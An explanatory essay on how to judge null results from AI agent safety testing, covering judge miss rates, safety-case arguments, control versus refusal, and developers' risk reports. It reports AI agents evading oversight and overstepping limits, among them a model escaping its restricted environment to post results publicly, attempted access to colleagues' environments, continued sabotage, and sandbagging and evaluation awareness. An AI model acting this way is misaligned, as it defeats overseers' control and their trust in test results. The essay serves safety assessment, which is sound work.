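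For a null result, the most important figure is how many real successes a judge misses. The human annotator identified 48 successes, of which one judge missed 21 and another missed 35. If a test contained two real successes and misses were independent, the first judge would miss both 19% of the time and the second 53%. One person, the study's first author, assigned the labels, so the miss rates are uncertain. Wan and colleagues sensibly recommend checking a judge against a small labelled sample before relying on it.

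A judge can also fail to return a label. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 returned no usable label for 5 of 100 items because of its provider's content controls. A tester who scored missing labels as "no harm found" would make the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

Checking what an agent changed avoids many of these problems, but only if the tester checks the right things. Zhang and colleagues used 81 general checks for events such as crashes and leaked secrets, along with hundreds written for particular apps. In the part of the study where the general checks ran, 80 runs broke an app's security, but only app-specific checks detected them, so the researchers would have reported no successful attacks there if they had used the general checks alone.

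### From the report to the headline

The July 2026 incident shows how news coverage can leave out clean results. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and five of the seven models attacked nobody. Moon (2026)'s headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, gives neither figure. OpenAI's part in the spree was a single run. The summary beneath the headline mentions "harmful activity", whereas UK AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Both descriptions are defensible, since the agents did try to do harm, but they leave very different impressions.

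The summary of Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* says that the evaluation exposed "a growing problem of control", but one exercise can't show that a problem is growing. In the institute's later simulations, newer Anthropic models attacked less, while a newer OpenAI model attacked more.

Those simulations also produced a null result for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum did include the main caveat, that the model may have recognised the test, in the summary of its article. But it described Anthropic and the institute as disagreeing about why newer models behaved better, which makes two tentative explanations sound like a dispute.

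*Science* drew a more reassuring conclusion from the failed attempts in *Agents of Chaos* than the paper did. A short summary of the UK sabotage tests could just as easily be too reassuring. "No model sabotaged the research unprompted" is true of both rounds, but it leaves out that three of the four models in the second round sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way.

### How long a result lasts

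Even an accurately reported result applies only to the system tested. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so many requests, although Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had refused none. The filter returned no reason for the refusals, so the researchers couldn't find out what had changed. Refusals can also disappear, as in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, where a November re-check produced none.

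The software around the model changes even faster. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code went from version 2.1.246 on 26 August to 2.1.322 on 12 November, or 76 version numbers in 78 days. If the mailbox company used such a program and ran ten campaigns a day, 299 campaigns would take a month, and the last could be testing software about 30 versions newer than the first.

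Testers can freeze the software version, as *Permission Denied* (2026) did for its benchmark of coding agents. When Opus 5 came out, its requests failed on the frozen software before the model gave any usable response. Counting these errors as safe behaviour would have given Opus 5 a perfect record. *Permission Denied* excluded those runs and tested the model on a newer version.

Sometimes a null result is overturned because someone looks again. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that the company found only in August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. In a second search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so the null result from that search depends partly on how well a Claude model recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

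### Questions for a published null result

A reader who comes across a report that an agent refused every time should ask:

- How many teams or testers tried, and how many of them reported what they found?
- What counts as one trial, and how many independent trials were there?
- How often do the same testers break a model known to misbehave, and how often do they break an acceptable one?
- Did the model refuse, did a filter block the request, or was the agent unable to act?
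- Who or what decided that an attempt had failed, and how many real successes does that judge miss?
- Which model, software, tools and filter settings did the testers use, and on what date?
- What did the testers themselves say that the result doesn't show?

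## Where a null result belongs in a safety argument

If a company has good answers to all these questions about a null result, it still has to decide what role the result plays in its argument that the agent is safe. It could rest the whole argument on 200 campaigns that found no misbehavior, or write an argument that would hold if nobody had run them.

### From a top claim to the evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim about what will not happen, breaks it into checkable sub-claims, and gives evidence for each. Assumptions connect the evidence to the claims. They are easy to leave out, and most disagreements about refusal turn out to be about them.

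*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a model might manipulate the staff of the company that built it. The top claim in the safety argument is that the chance of the model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of the company is below a stated limit, such as one in a million per year. The weights could get out through a cyberattack or through an employee the model had bribed, threatened or deceived, so each route needs its own sub-claim and evidence. The paper's diagrams also include "side warrants", conditions that must hold for an argument to work. For instance, a model's failure to manipulate anyone in a test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying.

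Clean trials alone can't establish that the risk of an escape is below one in a million per year, since that would take about three million years of operation without one.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing a whole system. The developer describes what it wants to deploy and where, names the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the surroundings, divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and then assesses the risk from parts acting together. Tests that attack one agent at a time provide no evidence for the last step, which covers risks like the one that arose when Ash passed a compromised document to another agent without being asked.

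Clymer and colleagues also want each safety case to cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to justify the system again. Auditors would keep checking the case in the meantime and withdraw approval if new evidence defeated it. Reviewers would also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. This seems especially useful for null results, because someone then has to explain how an unsafe agent could have produced the same result.

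### What an agent cannot do and what it will not do

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. The table applies them to an agent that might pay a fraudster.

| Kind of argument | Claim | What the evidence has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent could not make the payment in any realistic setting | Testers drew out everything the agent can do |
| Control | The agent could not make the payment given the restrictions around it | Testers were about as good as real attackers at getting round the restrictions |
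| Trustworthiness | The agent could make the payment but will not | The agent will behave in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the agent safe | The adviser is at least as reliable as human decision-makers |

In a control argument, in this sense, all the safeguards are outside the model. A company that counts the model's refusals as a control is therefore making a trustworthiness argument, despite the name. If it treats refusal as a screen, it is making a control argument.

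Refusals are evidence only that an agent will not do something. In a test of what an agent can do, a model that declines to write a manipulative message gets the same score as one that can't write it. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore suggest removing refusals first, by testing a version trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones, by training the model to manipulate, or by using prompts to get around its refusals. Clymer and colleagues treat training on examples of the task as the best method available at the time. If a model still fails after that, the null result is strong evidence of inability, because unwillingness is a much less likely explanation.

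A null result isn't conclusive, since a model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose. Dassanayake and colleagues describe checks for this, such as adding random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse, whereas one that is hiding the ability may at first get better. They caution that these methods can't yet give complete assurance.

One example of an acceptable result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If failed attempts were the only evidence, showing this would take 4,603 independent attempts per task, with no successes. Realistic manipulation tests need human participants, so few companies could meet this standard for even one manipulation task.

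Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on arguments from inability, and to move to other kinds of argument as AI became more powerful. For an office agent, that first argument is unavailable even if the model is quite weak, because the agent's job is to send emails and pay bills. A company can still make the agent unable to pay a fraudster, but only by taking away the permissions it would need. That inability lasts until someone changes the permissions, even if the provider supplies a new model.

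### Two hundred clean campaigns with refusal as a control

Suppose the company wants its email agent to pay suppliers' invoices as well as answer letters. The unacceptable outcome is a payment to a fraudster who writes in. Hired testers run 200 independent campaigns to cause such a payment, and the agent refuses every time. Past records suggest that the company will face about 20 serious campaigns a year, and it can tolerate an average of one fraudulent payment every two years.

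| Part of the argument | What the company writes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Strangers will cause fewer than 0.5 fraudulent payments a year on average | The parts below |
| Sub-claim | The agent will face at most 20 serious campaigns a year | Mail records |
| Sub-claim | The agent gives way in at most 1.5% of campaigns like the testers' | 200 campaigns without a failure (95% upper bound) |
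| Assumption | Real campaigns will be no more effective than the testers', and the agent will stay as it was | None from the 200 campaigns |
| Calculation | 20 × 1.5% = 0.3 payments a year | |

The 1.5% is sound for campaigns like the ones the testers ran, but the claim is about other people's campaigns, so it depends on the assumption. Clymer and colleagues call a difference between the test setting and real use a distribution shift. One of their examples is a test in which evaluators put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users collectively will.

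The null result supports a single company's claim, but not the claim of a provider that sells the same agent to 10,000 such companies. The 200 test campaigns equal ten years of attacks on one company, but less than nine hours of attacks across all the provider's customers. If the agent fails in 1 campaign out of 1,000, it has an 82% chance of passing all 200 tests, and the provider's customers will still make about 200 fraudulent payments a year.

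The argument would fail if the provider updated the model, or if the testers could not break a similar agent that others break easily. It would also fail if serious campaigns rose to 34 a year, because the calculated result would no longer be under the limit.

If a fraudster then succeeds and the company adds the attack to its record as a 201st campaign, the upper bound rises to about 2.3%, or 0.47 payments a year, which is still just under the limit. Even at the original 0.3 payments a year, the chance of at least one payment in the first year was about 1 in 4. A manager could therefore say that the top claim still holds, although a claim that the agent *never* pays fraudsters would not.

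The manager would be relying on the wrong part of the argument. A fraudster who finds a message that works will send it again, and in the hijacking contest at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked when the researchers reran them. If ten of the next 20 campaigns reuse the message and half of those succeed, the company will make five fraudulent payments. One success therefore invalidates the assumption that attackers will do no better than the testers, even though it barely changes the estimated rate. The company should stop automatic payments until it has fixed the weakness, then test the changed agent from the beginning.

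### The same agent with refusal as a screen

In the other version of the argument, the company takes away the agent's permission to pay. The agent can only prepare payments, and only to accounts on a list of suppliers that it can't edit. A staff member approves each payment and phones the supplier, on the number in the contract, before adding or changing an account. The system also records everything the agent does in a log the agent can't alter.

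| Part of the argument | What the company writes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Strangers will cause fewer than 0.5 fraudulent payments a year on average | The parts below |
| Sub-claim | The agent will face at most 20 serious campaigns a year | Mail records |
| Assumption | The agent gives way every time | None needed |
| Sub-claim | The agent cannot make a payment or edit the list | Permission settings, and tests with a model that refuses nothing |
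| Sub-claim | Staff wrongly approve at most 2% of fraudulent requests | 149 planted requests, none approved (95% upper bound) |
| Calculation | 20 × 2% = 0.4 payments a year | |

The 200 campaigns are no longer part of the argument, but it still depends on a null result. It now relies mostly on the approval step, and the evidence for that step is that staff turned down all 149 planted requests. The company has replaced a claim about a model with a claim about its staff. This is an improvement because the telephone call checks the request against something the fraudster doesn't control. Staff who only read the agent's summary of the request would add little more protection than a second model reading the same thread.

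The planted requests should therefore look like ones from a deceived agent, with the fraudster's story already in the summary. They should also continue after deployment. If the agent is good at refusing fraudulent requests, staff may see a real fraud only once every few years, and people who have approved hundreds of genuine invoices in a row may stop making the call.

The argument would fail if staff skipped the calls or if the agent had an unlisted route to the money, such as asking a colleague in accounts to make an urgent transfer. Logging helps the company notice an attack, sometimes in time to recover the money, and block the same message when it comes back. The calculation leaves out logging because logging doesn't prevent a payment.

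If a later attack fools the agent but not the staff, the argument is unchanged, because one of its premises was that the agent would be fooled. The company has learned that its agent is easier to fool than the tests suggested, which may mean more work for the people who approve payments. If the staff are fooled too and the money goes out, the argument is damaged more than the first version would have been. One failure in 150 requests raises the upper bound for staff to about 3.1%, or 0.62 payments a year, which is over the limit. More planted requests would have left some margin below the limit. But it should at least be easier to find out whether someone made a telephone call than to find out why a model was fooled.

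The agent's refusals still help. If the agent and the staff fail independently, the two bounds together imply about 0.006 fraudulent payments a year, or one every 170 years. The company can hope for that rate without including it in the safety argument.

The argument also covers only payments. The company would need a separate sub-claim for disclosures, such as revealing a supplier's prices in an ordinary reply, and for some disclosures its only evidence might be refusals.

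### Other work for the same result

A null result can be useful even if it doesn't support a failure rate. The 200 campaigns were also a search for a counterexample, and the value of a failed search depends on what it could have found. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins like the four it knew about, the first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This was a sensible way to find attacks on outsiders, but it wasn't designed to detect misbehaviour that stayed inside a test machine, so the clean result is no evidence about that kind of misbehaviour.

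A clean record can also guide further testing if the results are broken down by method. Suppose that in 180 of the 200 campaigns the testers put their story in the body of an email, and in the other 20 they put it in an attachment. The upper bound is 1.5% overall, but 1.7% for email bodies and 14% for attachments. Another 100 campaigns using email bodies would hardly change the 1.7%, while 100 more using attachments would bring the 14% down to about 2.5%.

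A developer could instead require a null result before a limited release. An agent that gives way in 5% of campaigns has almost no chance of getting through 200 without a failure, so this requirement would keep out clearly bad agents. An agent that gives way in 1% of campaigns would get through 13% of the time, so the limits on the release have to contain the harm from agents like that.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a release of this kind within the company. Staff had limited, monitored use of a model built to work unattended for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given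 up when they met the same restrictions, so the environment had gone without escapes partly because those models stopped trying.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better on long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the low-severity cases was an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI notes that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same thing again, so a clean replay may be partly due to chance.

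After restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in several weeks. The word "serious" matters, given what counted as low severity. Without the number of sessions, nobody can use the statement to put an upper bound on how often serious circumvention happens. The statement is a reasonable basis for continuing a limited release that the company can pause again, but it would be weak support for a wide one.

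The email company could begin in the same way, with one department and small payments. A quiet first quarter would show little, because at 20 serious campaigns a year the agent would face only about five in three months, and five refusals give an upper bound of 45%. The early months are more useful for revealing problems that no hostile tester was looking for, such as paying a genuine invoice twice, but only if someone is checking the payments. The company should decide beforehand which findings would make it stop.

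### How developers and reviewers treat missing misbehaviour

OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

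OpenAI's account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed in November. It describes how the company relies on different layers of safeguards as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI says that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and investigations after the event once staff use the model outside isolation, and even more once the public does.

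During research, then, OpenAI treats a model's good behaviour much as a screen. It relies on that behaviour more after release, when the most people are trying to make the model misbehave. It does so for a practical reason, since a completely isolated model would be no use to customers, and by then the model has also had more training and testing. But a null result then has to support more of the safety argument than it did in the laboratory.

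Isolation has also failed. In September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to a 日本時事新聞 report based on OpenAI's account. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to escape their restricted environments. A failed escape is also a null result, and it raises the same questions about effort and skill as a refusal.

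The third claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that undiscovered, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, each weaker than the claim itself. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current models' alignment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and the particular training these models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

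Four moderate reasons can together make a strong one, as long as they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the assessment of the current models could be too favourable, and perhaps so could the experience with earlier models, which came partly from tests.

The report also considers what would happen if the models were misaligned. It calls catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be if it is general and unknown. Anthropic is less confident in its other safeguards against general, unknown misalignment, so the argument there depends more on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

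Outside reviewers have had very different amounts of evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they can't look for failures it leaves out.

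METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that cited only the first judgement would leave out the doubt about whether its models had crossed that threshold.

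METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so outside readers have to take METR's weighing of it on trust.

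Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some of that structure. But no single incident would refute a claim that something is "very unlikely", whereas a few fraudulent payments would soon refute the email company's limit of one every two years. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

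OpenAI has begun to be more open about the limits of its tests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and aims to explain where each falls short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, are to work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). If they can measure how often those tests miss such behaviour, readers will know better how far to trust a clean result from OpenAI.
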